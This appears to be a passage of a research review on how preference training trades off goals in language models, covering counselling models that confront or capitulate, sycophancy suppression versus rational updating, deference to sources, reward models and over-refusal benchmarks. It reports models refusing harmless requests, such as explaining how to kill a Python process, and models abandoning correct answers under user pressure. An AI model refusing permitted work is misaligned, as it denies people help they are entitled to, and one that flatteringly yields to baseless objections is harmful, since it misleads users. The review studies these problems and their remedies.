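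The three models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are open-weight and were already tuned to follow instructions. Training used direct preference optimization (DPO) with β at 0.5, a fairly conservative setting, and made three passes through the pairs. It used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. A judge from a different model family compared each trained model's replies with those of its own starting model on the 142 test conversations.

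### Goal persistence fell on all three models

Before training, all three models failed mainly by confronting the client. Of the replies sampled from Qwen2.5-7B, 60% were confrontational and only 3% capitulated. The table lists these shares alongside each trained model's win-rates against its starting model.

| Failure penalised | Model | Share of its replies with that failure | Training pairs | Goal-persistence win-rate | Attunement win-rate |
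|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | Qwen3-8B | 35% | 527 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Confrontation | Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 700 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Confrontation | Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 310 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Capitulation | Qwen3-8B | 8.5% | 499 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Capitulation | Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 20 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Capitulation | Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 47 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Goal persistence fell below parity in all nine confrontation runs (three random seeds per model), and eight of the nine drops were statistically significant on their own. Across its three runs, Qwen3-8B won 136 comparisons on goal persistence, tied 69 and lost 221. Relabelling its training data with a different judge gave almost the same result (0.41 for persistence and 0.58 for attunement).

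The gain in attunement is less consistent. It is clear on Qwen3-8B but absent on Qwen2.5-7B, even though Qwen2.5-7B confronted clients the most and so had the most room to improve. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was not significant in any single run, only when the researchers pooled all three. Pooling treats the 426 comparisons as independent, although they cover the same 142 conversations three times, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

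Scores for individual replies suggest that the loss of persistence was mild. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.923 out of 3 for goal persistence before training and 2.915 after the run with the lowest win-rate (0.38), a net loss of one point across 142 replies. Attunement rose from 2.254 to 2.394, a net gain of about 20 points. Chen and colleagues put little weight on these averages, because the starting model was already near the top of the scale and the uncertainty intervals overlap. A high starting score can hide an improvement, but it leaves plenty of room for a decline, and a model that had begun dropping the goal would have scored well below 2.9. The side-by-side judge probably detected replies that still mentioned the goal but pressed it less.

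### What changed in the replies

In one test conversation, a student said that the behaviour under discussion was normal at university. The starting model asked whether the student had thought about the effects on health, relationships or schoolwork. The trained model answered, "If you're not concerned, that's okay too", and added that it was good they were talking about it. The attunement score rose from 1 to 3. Chen and colleagues present this as an example of the gain, but the trained model also left out the question that might have moved the conversation forward.

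In the example of the client with five or six beers, the starting model's reply said that this many in an evening can still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about that. The trained model's reply agreed with the client and dropped the concern, and the goal-persistence score fell from 3 to 2. Even a 2 may be too high, because the scoring rules give 0 to a reply that endorses the client's harmful framing as simply correct.

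The starting model's reply wasn't ideal either, because its remark about binge drinking resembles the comment about social drinking that Moyers and colleagues class as confronting. An MI supervisor might well have asked a trainee to drop the remark, but would have wanted to keep the question.

To see whether such changes were systematic, Chen and colleagues counted stock phrases. For Qwen3-8B, the share of replies with a directive phrase such as "you should" or "have you considered" fell from 31.0% to 22.1%, or from 44 replies to about 31. The share with a phrase that concedes or gives permission, such as "that's okay", rose slightly, from 9.9% to 11.3%. The researchers conclude that the model became less persistent mainly by pushing less.

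That explanation fits Qwen3-8B better than the other two models. Directive phrases were already rare in Llama-3.1-8B (4.9% of replies) and barely changed. Instead, the share of its replies containing reflective phrases such as "it sounds like" rose from 54.2% to 66.2%, and its replies became 13% shorter. In Qwen2.5-7B, none of the three phrase counts changed by more than 1.4 percentage points, yet goal persistence fell as much as in the other models. Only 7.8% of its replies initially contained directive phrases, which is also hard to reconcile with the judge rating 60% of its sampled replies as confrontational. The phrase lists evidently miss much of what the judge was responding to.

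### Penalties on failures the model rarely commits

Chen and colleagues attribute the two penalties' different effects to the failures the models already had. All three models often confronted clients but rarely capitulated, so the penalty on capitulation had little behaviour to change. If this holds generally, developers need to know how the starting model fails, as well as what the preference pairs contain, to predict the effect of a preference set.

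The idea fits the way DPO works, but the experiments support it less firmly than the table might suggest, because capitulation, the rarer failure, also supplied fewer training pairs. Qwen2.5-7B made three passes over 20 pairs, with 16 pairs per update, so it received only a handful of updates, compared with about 130 when the penalty was on confrontation. A model will barely change after so little training, whatever the pairs contain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't treat the small capitulation sets as a strong test.

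After training with 47 pairs against replies that drop the goal, Llama-3.1-8B unexpectedly became slightly less persistent. Its goal persistence fell to 0.43, with 17 wins, 36 losses and 89 ties. The drop is statistically significant if ties are excluded, and is a little over half as large as the drop from penalising confrontation. It comes from a single run, so it may not repeat, but neither the number of pairs nor the rarity of capitulation explains it.

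That leaves Qwen3-8B as the only fair test, and its 499 capitulation pairs had almost no effect. The source of the rejected replies complicates even this result. The model produced roughly 150 capitulating replies in 1,808 samples, so the 499 pairs must have reused some of them or included scripted ones.

The comparison between scripted and on-policy replies has a similar problem. When the rejected replies were all scripted confrontation, Qwen3-8B learned to rank about 80% of the training pairs correctly, but its win-rates stayed near parity, at 0.48 for persistence and 0.54 for attunement. Chen and colleagues report the same two win-rates, to three decimal places, for a pilot that used one pass through the data and half the learning rate, and they attribute the pilot's lack of change to too small an update. If both results come from the same run, the later success of on-policy replies could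 be partly due to the stronger training.

The size of the effect doesn't follow the failure rates either. Confrontation was two and a half times as common in Qwen2.5-7B as in Llama-3.1-8B, but both models lost almost the same amount of persistence. A model's existing failures may determine whether a penalty has an effect, but not how large it is. Testing this properly would require equal numbers of on-policy pairs for each failure, perhaps from a model that capitulates often.

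### Where the lost persistence comes from

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the penalty itself. Confrontational replies pursue the goal, so lowering their probability also lowers the model's tendency to pursue it. They support this with two comparisons on Qwen3-8B, shown here with 95% intervals:

| Change to Qwen3-8B | Goal-persistence win-rate | Attunement win-rate |
|---|---|---|
| One added sentence of instructions, no training | 0.45 (0.37–0.53) | 0.81 (0.74–0.87) |
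| Supervised fine-tuning on good replies | 0.35 (0.28–0.43) | 0.52 (0.44–0.60) |
| DPO against capitulation | 0.52 (0.44–0.60) | 0.53 (0.45–0.62) |
| DPO against both failures | 0.42 (0.34–0.51) | 0.58 (0.50–0.66) |
| DPO against confrontation | 0.40 (0.35–0.45) | 0.61 (0.56–0.65) |
| DPO against confrontation, β = 0.05 | 0.26 (0.20–0.34) | 0.73 (0.65–0.80) |

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) result is the hardest to reconcile with their account. SFT penalised nothing, yet goal persistence plainly fell, to 0.35. The intervals for SFT and DPO overlap, so SFT wasn't clearly worse than DPO on this score. Chen and colleagues say that SFT did not reproduce the trade-off. It's true that attunement didn't improve, but SFT still reduced persistence.

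The chosen replies may therefore be partly responsible for the loss of goal persistence. A reply needed a goal persistence score of only 2 to qualify, while the starting model averaged 2.92 on the test conversations. Different judges may have given these scores, so the comparison is rough. The instructions for writing good replies also discouraged pressing the client. They allowed "at most, one gentle open question" or a reflection of both sides, and said not to force even that into every reply.

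In one chosen reply, the counsellor tells a client that morning coffee sounds like "a whole experience you really value" and doesn't mention cutting down. The reflection is warm and accurate, and it scored 2 for goal persistence. But Moyers and colleagues give counsellors a low mark for softening sustain talk if they often reflect the benefits of staying the same. A model that learned to imitate such replies would probably become less persistent even without a penalty for confrontation.

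The chosen replies can't be the whole explanation, because DPO against capitulation drew on the same pool and left persistence unchanged on Qwen3-8B. Suppose again that the model scores replies by adding up weighted features, one of which is pressing the client's goal. SFT lowers that feature's weight if the chosen replies press the goal less than the model's own average reply, while DPO lowers it if they press less than the rejected replies. All three results would follow if the chosen replies press the goal less than the model's usual replies and confrontational ones, but more than capitulating ones. On this account, persistence falls when the chosen replies press the goal less than the replies training compares them with, and penalising confrontation is one way to create that contrast. Repeating the experiment with chosen replies at least as persistent as the starting model's own would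 test this explanation.

In the other comparison, Chen and colleagues added one sentence to the untrained model's instructions, telling it to reflect the client's position and honour the client's autonomy without arguing, while "keeping the session's direction open". Attunement rose to 0.81, compared with 0.61 from DPO. They conclude that a model can become more attuned without giving up the client's goal, and that the optimisation is what causes the goal to be lost.

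The goal persistence scores alone are thin evidence that prompting does better than DPO. The prompted model scored 0.45 and the DPO model 0.40, with overlapping intervals. The prompted model's score isn't significantly below parity, but it rests on a third as many comparisons as the DPO model's. The data are compatible with prompting having no effect on goal persistence, and also with prompting reducing it as much as DPO does.

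The DPO run at β = 0.05 gives a stronger comparison, because its attunement (0.73) is much closer to the prompted model's. Its goal persistence was only 0.26, and the two models' intervals for persistence are well separated. Prompting therefore achieved a large gain in attunement with a much smaller loss of persistence than this form of DPO. This still doesn't isolate optimisation as the cause, because the added sentence specified both goals, while the preference pairs penalised only one failure. Training on pairs that reward both goals might have done better.

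The β = 0.05 run is also the main evidence that holding the model less tightly to its starting point makes the trade-off worse. Chen and colleagues describe a steady decline from 0.40 at β = 0.5 to 0.38 at β = 0.3 and 0.26 at β = 0.05, but the 0.40 is an average over three seeds and the other two figures come from a single seed. On that seed, β = 0.5 and β = 0.3 gave identical win-rates on both measures, so the effect appears only in the one run at β = 0.05.

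### Penalising both failures

If penalising confrontation makes a model less persistent, one remedy is to penalise capitulation as well. Chen and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B with five mixtures of rejected replies, from all capitulation to all confrontation. As the share of confrontation rose, the goal-persistence win-rate fell from 0.52 to 0.46, 0.42, 0.41 and 0.40. Attunement stayed at 0.53 for the first two mixtures and then rose to 0.58, 0.60 and 0.61. None of the mixtures clearly improved attunement without reducing persistence.

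In the even mixture, adding capitulation pairs offset little of the loss in goal persistence, if any. The mixed runs used 996 pairs, so an even split contained about 498 confrontational replies, nearly as many as the 527 in the run that penalised only confrontation, and a similar number of capitulation pairs. Goal persistence was 0.42, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 in the three runs without capitulation pairs.

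Even so, Chen and colleagues conclude that training a counsellor to handle resistance "needs a signal against both failures, not either alone". Their own experiment with such a signal shifted the balance between the two failures without improving the overall trade-off. Elsewhere in the paper, they explain that a penalty on capitulation does nothing because the model rarely capitulates. If that is right, adding it to another penalty shouldn't do much either.

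The recommendation could still be right for a different kind of signal. Training could sample new replies from the model and add them to the rejected pool if the model begins to capitulate, or it could reward persistence directly. The study did not test either approach, or any training method designed to balance several goals.

Chen and colleagues call the line traced by the five mixtures a frontier, but it shows what this version of DPO achieved with these pairs, not the limit of what Qwen3-8B can do. The prompted model scored higher than the even mixture on both measures, clearly so on attunement. A true Pareto frontier would have to lie at least as far out as the prompted model.

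### How far the result extends

The study scored one reply at a time, while Moyers and colleagues designed the MITI for 20-minute segments. This difference matters most when judging capitulation. A counsellor may agree with a client for a turn to build rapport and return to the subject of drinking two minutes later, and the manual allows for counsellors sometimes attending to sustain talk for this reason. A single-reply test would count that as a loss of persistence. It would also miss sessions in which each concession looks reasonable but the counsellor never returns to the goal. A model that has become slightly softer in every reply could show either pattern.

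All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, and Chen and colleagues make no claim about larger ones. A larger model might be better at separating the tone of a confrontational reply from its purpose. The preference sets were also small, limited by the amount of sustain talk in AnnoMI, and the researchers don't know how the effect would change with far more data.

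The model's loss of persistence is a drawback only because the client chose the goal. If a company had set the goal, for example to keep a customer from cancelling a subscription, the same change might be an improvement.

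## Does training against agreement or compliance also suppress the justified kind?

Training against agreement or compliance often suppresses the justified kind too, but not always. Models trained to hold their ground against baseless objections have become worse at accepting real corrections, and models trained to refuse harmful requests have started refusing harmless ones. Similarly, in the counselling result, models that learned to push clients less also became less persistent in pursuing the client's goal. But when the training data include both justified and unjustified cases, models quite often improve at handling both.

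### Moving a threshold or improving discrimination

Suppose a model changes its answer whenever a user's message scores above a threshold for how convincing it seems. Suppose also that these scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for baseless objections and 1 for real evidence.

| | Threshold | Average score of real evidence | Changes a right answer after a baseless objection | Corrects a wrong answer after real evidence |
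|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 | 50% | 84% |
| Higher threshold | 1 | 1 | 16% | 50% |
| Better discrimination | 1 | 2 | 16% | 84% |

Raising the threshold cuts both the bad and the good changes by 34 percentage points. In the last row, the model has also learned to tell evidence from mere objection, so only the bad changes decrease. A test that counted only abandoned right answers would give the last two rows the same score.

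Depending on the preference pairs, training can suppress only unjustified agreement or the justified kind as well. If the chosen response always repeats the model's original answer, the model can satisfy the loss by changing its answer less often, whatever the user said. The content of the user's message starts to matter only when some pairs reward changing the answer. Similarly, if the chosen response is always a refusal, the model can satisfy the loss by refusing more often, regardless of how dangerous the request looks.

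### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

Models often abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Researchers attribute this behavior partly to preference data, and it has appeared in deployed chatbots. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when developers train models against it.

Their test has two turns. The model first answers a question with no outside influence. It then receives either a pressure message, in which the user names a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?", or an evidence message containing a reference note that supports the right answer. Unsupported yielding means abandoning a right answer under pressure, and rational updating means correcting a wrong one after evidence:

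$$R_{\text{yield}} = P(\text{wrong after pressure} \mid \text{right at first}), \qquad R_{\text{update}} = P(\text{right after evidence} \mid \text{wrong at first})$$

The researchers used four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about obscure subjects), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems). Before training, Llama-3.1, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 abandoned 50% to 74% of their correct answers, averaged over the datasets, while Qwen3 abandoned only 17%. All four corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers after reading the note. When the user presented the same text as a personal opinion, that rate fell by 7 to 15 percentage points.

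Ma and colleagues then trained each model with direct preference optimization (DPO) in three ways. The anti-pressure pairs rewarded keeping a right answer, the updating pairs rewarded correcting a wrong one after evidence, and joint training used both sets. The table shows the percentage-point changes for two of the models on held-out questions. Each cell gives the change in yielding (a fall is good), then the change in updating after a reference note (a rise is good).

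| Model and training | TruthfulQA | PopQA | EX-FEVER | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, anti-pressure | -26.6 / +0.1 | -41.9 / +9.6 | -32.9 / -53.7 | -25.9 / -18.3 |
| Llama-3.1, updating | +20.7 / +7.8 | -26.4 / +11.5 | +4.2 / -12.5 | +11.7 / +15.0 |
| Llama-3.1, joint | -20.8 / +11.9 | -46.9 / +13.5 | -26.4 / +0.9 | +11.1 / +7.3 |
| Qwen3, anti-pressure | +12.6 / +12.6 | +17.4 / +2.3 | +4.5 / -6.3 | +9.9 / -1.7 |
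| Qwen3, updating | +7.7 / +2.4 | +23.6 / -5.4 | -7.4 / +7.4 | +12.9 / +21.3 |
| Qwen3, joint | +17.5 / +6.9 | +7.7 / +3.2 | -0.3 / +0.4 | +7.2 / -2.6 |

The most striking loss is on EX-FEVER, where anti-pressure training cut Llama-3.1's yielding by 32.9 points but also cut its updating by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a note and 48.9 points when it came as the user's opinion. If the model's updating rate on the test questions was near 80% before training, as it was on the calibration questions (those used to build the training data), the trained model corrected only about a quarter of its mistakes after reading the note.

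However, EX-FEVER has only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer counts as a correction. Before training, Llama-3.1 changed 91% of its right answers under pressure and 80% of its wrong ones after evidence. It seems to have been switching whenever a second message arrived, more than weighing the evidence. Some of the updating that training removed was therefore probably not very rational, although ignoring a reference note is still a bad outcome.

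On PopQA, the result was the opposite. Anti-pressure training alone made Llama-3.1 yield much less and update somewhat more, and joint training did better still. Assuming similar starting rates on the test questions, joint training cut yielding from about 60% to 13% and raised updating from about 68% to 81%. In terms of the worked example, the gap between the average scores of evidence and objections grew from 0.2 to 2.0, so this model did learn to tell the two apart.

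Across all four models, anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues count nine of those 12 as trade-offs because at least one of the two measures of updating (with the note or with the user's opinion) fell, even if only slightly. If training had no real effect on updating, and each measure was equally likely to rise or fall independently of the other, at least one would still fall in nine of 12 combinations on average. The sizes of the losses are better evidence than the count. Both Llama models updated much less on EX-FEVER and AQuA after training, while most of the other losses were much smaller.

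Joint training improved yielding and both measures of updating in nine of the 16 combinations. These were three datasets each for Llama-3.1 and Gemma-3, two for Llama-3.2 and one for Qwen3.

### Why Qwen3 got worse

Anti-pressure training made Qwen3 yield more on all four datasets, the opposite of the intended effect. Ma and colleagues call Qwen3 the hardest case because it yielded little and updated a lot before the training. This starting point explains why Qwen3 had little room to improve, but not why it got worse.

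The researchers built the training pairs from each model's own behaviour on the calibration questions. For every model, the number of anti-pressure pairs is within three of the number of calibration questions on which the model had already kept a right answer under pressure. Llama-3.1 had 336 of each, while Qwen3 had 1,006 pairs and about 1,003 such questions. If the pairs came from those conversations, the model had already given the chosen response and not the rejected one. Qwen3 would then have had the most training of this kind, despite having the least to learn from it. Ren and Sutherland showed that training a model to make already unlikely responses even less likely can have odd side effects.

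A control experiment fits this explanation. When the researchers ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses alone, with the same settings, Qwen3's yielding fell on three of the four datasets. Joint SFT improved all three measures on three datasets, compared with one for DPO. So Qwen3's failure seems to come more from the use of rejected responses than from a basic conflict between resisting pressure and accepting evidence. Across the four models, however, joint SFT improved all three measures in nine of the 16 model-dataset combinations, the same number as DPO.

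### Shared components inside the model

Ma and colleagues also looked for an internal cause by estimating how much each neuron and attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) contributed to yielding and to updating. On TruthfulQA, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of their 50 most influential neurons, depending on the model, and 26 to 35 of their 50 most influential attention heads. Two random selections of 50 neurons would almost never share even one.

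They also measured the direction in which each kind of message shifted the model's internal activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, had an average between 0.40 and 0.84 for every model and dataset. If pressure and evidence work through much the same components, weakening the effect of one could also weaken the effect of the other.

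But some of this overlap would exist anyway. Both analyses compare a conversation that has a second message with one that doesn't, so they may pick up components that respond to any second message or that write a new answer. A neutral second message would have been a useful control. Neuron overlap also doesn't predict which models improve. Gemma-3 had the highest overlap on every dataset, yet joint training worked well on it. Qwen3 had the lowest overlap on three datasets and did worst. The similarity between directions fits the results better, since it was highest on average for Qwen3.

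As a preliminary remedy, the researchers removed the part each direction shared with the other, then pushed the model's activations along what was left. Updating then improved without more yielding in 10 of 36 settings, up from 5. The gains were small. In Llama-3.1's best setting, out of 120 test questions, the model yielded on five fewer and corrected its answers to three more after a note and one more after a user's opinion.

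### Deference to users and to reliable sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models defer to users mainly because they defer to whatever the prompt asserts. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added one sentence backing a wrong option, attributed to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or some other source. The models followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user.

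They also tested whether the models were seeking approval. In one condition, they told the model in its prompt that the user would see its answer and might respond. In another, they told it that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false claim swayed the models by a similar amount in both, which counts against the idea that the models agree to please the reader.

If deference to users is part of a general habit of deferring, reducing it should also make models less responsive to good sources. To check this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong, with the user or source now backing the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 is much less sycophantic by this measure, but it also distinguishes less between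 a user's guess and a reliable source.

A model that knows the subject well may be right to ignore a textbook's bare verdict, since the sources gave no reasons and half the suggestions were wrong. Differences in how confident models are in their first answers could also produce this pattern. The researchers therefore changed the behaviour within single models, using instructions not to be sycophantic and, for the open-weight models, adjustments to internal activations. The instructions mentioned only users, but deference to sources fell along with deference to users. The two drops were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for the two open-weight ones. None of these interventions was preference training, so the problem isn't limited to DPO.

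Their most direct evidence comes from setting 1,000 weights to zero, about one in ten million, in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They chose these weights using only examples of deference to users. Deference to users fell, including on new questions and phrasings, while performance on standard benchmarks barely changed. The models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, even when the source was right. Since nothing about sources had influenced the choice of weights, this is better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap between lists of neurons.

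However, the two kinds of deference share only some of these weights. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of deference to sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original set. When they used new examples of deference to users, 70% to 85% matched. Many of the weights that support deference to users may therefore have little to do with useful updating, which could allow a more selective intervention.

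The format of these tests may exaggerate the conflict. Shapira and colleagues told the models to return only the letter of an option. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the measured trade-off between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. When a model can reason before answering, even a challenge that contains no information can prompt it to find its own mistake.

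### Accepting a suggestion that happens to be right

A training method called SMART is also based on reasoning. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) had models search through many chains of reasoning, exploring more branches where the model was unsure. They scored each step by how much it reduced uncertainty about the correct answer, then used those scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

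To check for over-correction, they collected 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly, then had the user tentatively suggest the right answer in each. The table compares how often models accepted those suggestions with how accurate the models were when the user's question contained a mistake.

| Method | Mistral-7B: accuracy despite user's mistake | Mistral-7B: accepts right suggestion | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy despite user's mistake | Qwen2.5-7B: accepts right suggestion |
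|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| SFT against sycophancy | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

SFT against sycophancy seems to make models less likely to accept any suggestion, right or wrong, because they resist mistakes better than prompted models but accept far fewer correct suggestions. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method used here with rewards for the final answer, shows a milder form of the same trade-off. SMART does best on both measures, and its accuracy comes close to that of the untrained models without misleading information (48.4% for Mistral and 56.7% for Qwen2.5).

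Beigi and colleagues measure something different from rational updating as Ma and colleagues define it. Their simulated user suggests the right answer ("I think the answer is..."), admits to being unsure, and offers no evidence. A wrong guess would be worded the same way, so a model can respond well to both only by checking the suggestion against what it knows. Training on reasoning plausibly helps with that, but it may help less when the user brings a fact the model doesn't have, because the model then has to judge the evidence itself. The comparison also omits untrained models answering directly, so it is hard to say how much of the stubbornness SFT caused.

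### Reward models that always refuse or always answer

A similar problem appears in reward models trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. For their 54 small models, Tanwar and Atanasova define retention as the share of the single-goal specialists' correct answers that the models trained on both goals also get right:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{\text{both}} \cap (C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}})|}{|C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}}|}$$

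Each $C$ is the set of test items that a model gets right. The averages of 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks may not be the heavy loss they appear to be, judging by the results on XSTest. This benchmark pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that resemble them, and the reward model should score refusals higher on the unsafe requests and answers higher on the safe ones.

| Reward model trained on | Right on unsafe requests | Right on safe requests | Average |
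|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

Reward models trained only on harmlessness prefer refusing almost every request, while those trained only on helpfulness prefer answering almost every request, so neither kind does much better than chance overall. Only the models trained on both goals learned to distinguish requests that should be refused from those that should be answered. A model that always refuses and one that always answers would together get every item right, so under the retention measure even a reward model that distinguishes the requests well appears to have lost much of what it learned.

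The same caution applies to another of Tanwar and Atanasova's findings. On tests where the worse answer looks better, the harmlessness specialists beat the helpfulness specialists, by 74% to 23% in one case. They suggest that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to misleading answers. Yet on an easy test of ordinary helpfulness, the harmlessness specialists scored 18%, far below chance, and the helpfulness specialists 87%. A simpler explanation is that the helpfulness specialists score helpful-looking answers higher and the harmlessness specialists score them lower, which helps the harmlessness specialists on tests where the worse answer looks better.

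The researchers then identified the most active 10% of neurons in each specialist. The two sets shared about 50% of their combined neurons, compared with 30% for random sets with the same distribution across layers. This baseline is stricter than the one Ma and colleagues used, so the overlap is less striking but easier to trust.

Silencing these neurons in the harmlessness specialists reduced accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 points. On XSTest, accuracy on unsafe requests fell by 27 points and accuracy on safe ones rose by 27, so the average stayed at 52%. The neurons had evidently been setting the threshold for refusal. Silencing the most active neurons in the models trained on both goals lowered accuracy on unsafe requests by 34 points without raising it on safe ones, so these models became worse at telling the two apart.

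In those mixed models, the neurons common to both specialists mattered most. Silencing them lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while silencing the neurons found in only one specialist never lowered scores by more than 1.2. The researchers also copied the activations of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed models. They scored each result +1 if the two specialists' activations changed performance in the same direction and -1 if in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks the average was -0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was -0.04, compared with +0.09, which is little evidence of conflict.

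These results show that the two goals have conflicting effects on the same neurons, at least in decisions about whether to refuse. They don't show that a model must sacrifice one goal for the other, and the XSTest results suggest that it doesn't have to.

### Over-refusal in chat models

Chat models vary widely in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks and used a judge model to label each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests a model refuses, and the harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe reply. The table gives some results on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are written to look risky.

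| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.85% | 4.30% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation (-0.03) with the rate of complying with harmful ones. If models differed only in their threshold for refusing, those that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones. Some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen-2.5-7B does better than Llama-3-8B on both measures, while Airavata-7B, a model developed for India, refuses 41% of harmless requests and still complies with 12% of harmful ones.

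A near-zero correlation between models doesn't mean that the trade-off is absent within any one of them. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.3-70B, over-refusal almost disappeared but harmful compliance rose, which looks more like a lower threshold for complying. From Qwen-1.5-7B to Qwen-2.5-7B, harmful compliance fell from 4.30% to 0.16% and over-refusal was about the same. The measure of harmful compliance is also noisy. Two judge models' ratings agreed closely on over-refusal but only weakly on harmful compliance, and such noise would hide a correlation if there were one.

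The models often refuse because of a word in the prompt rather than the request itself. Llama-2 refused to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), saying it would not help harm "any living being, including a Python process". Llama-3-8B refused to reply to a user who had written about being proud of their Jewish heritage, saying a response might seem discriminatory. The audit left out closed systems such as GPT and Claude, and most of its models are well behind those of late 2026, so its rates are weak evidence about the leading chatbots now.

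### Why correct labels can still teach over-refusal

Over-refusal can arise even when every training example has the right label. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* by comparing the gradients of different training examples, meaning the direction in which each example would move the model's parameters. Gradients from harmful requests closely resemble one another, probably because refusals are repetitive, so they add up along a few directions instead of partly cancelling out.

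For a harmless request that looks risky, let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ be the gradient from training the model to refuse it and $g_{\text{answer}}$ the gradient from training the model to answer it. A small training step on harmful requests, with learning rate $\eta$ and average gradient $\bar g$, changes the model's preference for refusing the harmless request by approximately

$$\Delta\left[\log p(\text{refusal}) - \log p(\text{answer})\right] \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}},\, \bar g\rangle$$

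The angle brackets measure how closely two directions align. Chen, Hao and colleagues found that $\bar g$ aligns more with refusing these requests than with answering them. For illustration, learning to refuse a question about making bombs can therefore push the model towards refusing a question about bath bombs, even without a training example of that refusal.

Their method, GOAL, finds the ten main directions in the gradients from harmful requests. It removes those directions from the gradients of the risky-looking harmless examples, so that training on those examples can't add to the drift towards refusal. It leaves the gradients from harmful requests unchanged, because weakening them might make the model less safe. A second term in the loss pushes the model's representations of harmful and risky-looking harmless requests further apart.

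The researchers trained three older chat models on 500 examples: 200 harmful requests, 200 plainly harmless ones and 100 harmless ones that look risky. The table compares GOAL with ordinary SFT. The first number is the share of harmless requests answered on OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult subset of OR-Bench, and the second is the safety score on JailbreakBench, which uses harmful requests.

| Model | Before | Ordinary SFT | GOAL |
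|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 62% / 90% | 58% / 96% | 70% / 97% |
| Llama-2-7B | 26% / 96% | 66% / 96% | 77% / 96% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20% / 96% | 59% / 97% | 73% / 97% |

On Gemma-7B, ordinary SFT made the model safer but caused a few more wrongful refusals, while GOAL made it safer and reduced wrongful refusals. On the Llama models, ordinary SFT achieved about three-quarters of GOAL's improvement on OR-Bench-Hard with no loss of safety on this test. Much of the benefit there came from including correctly answered examples near the boundary, and GOAL's gradient adjustments added less. GOAL also did better than ordinary SFT on two benchmarks that weren't used to create training examples, so it wasn't just learning the style of the training questions.

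*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) changes only the training data. It identifies the features of harmful training requests that come to trigger refusals, then trains the model on harmless requests that resemble those triggers instead of on generic harmless text. This substantially reduced over-refusal in several model families while preserving their defences against attempts to trick them into harmful replies. However, another language model extracts the triggers and may miss subtle harmful intent, so some of the supposedly harmless examples could teach the model being trained to comply with requests it should refuse.

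## How can preference data teach unwanted agreement that no example shows?

Preference training can make a model give in to users more often, even when none of the training pairs shows a model giving in. One explanation is that labellers slightly favour responses that agree with the user, and optimisation magnifies that preference. Another is that the model that wrote the chosen responses gives in more readily than the model that wrote the rejected ones, and training can pass on this difference through pairs that have nothing to do with disagreement. Researchers have tested the second explanation more directly, by swapping the models that wrote the responses and repeating the training.

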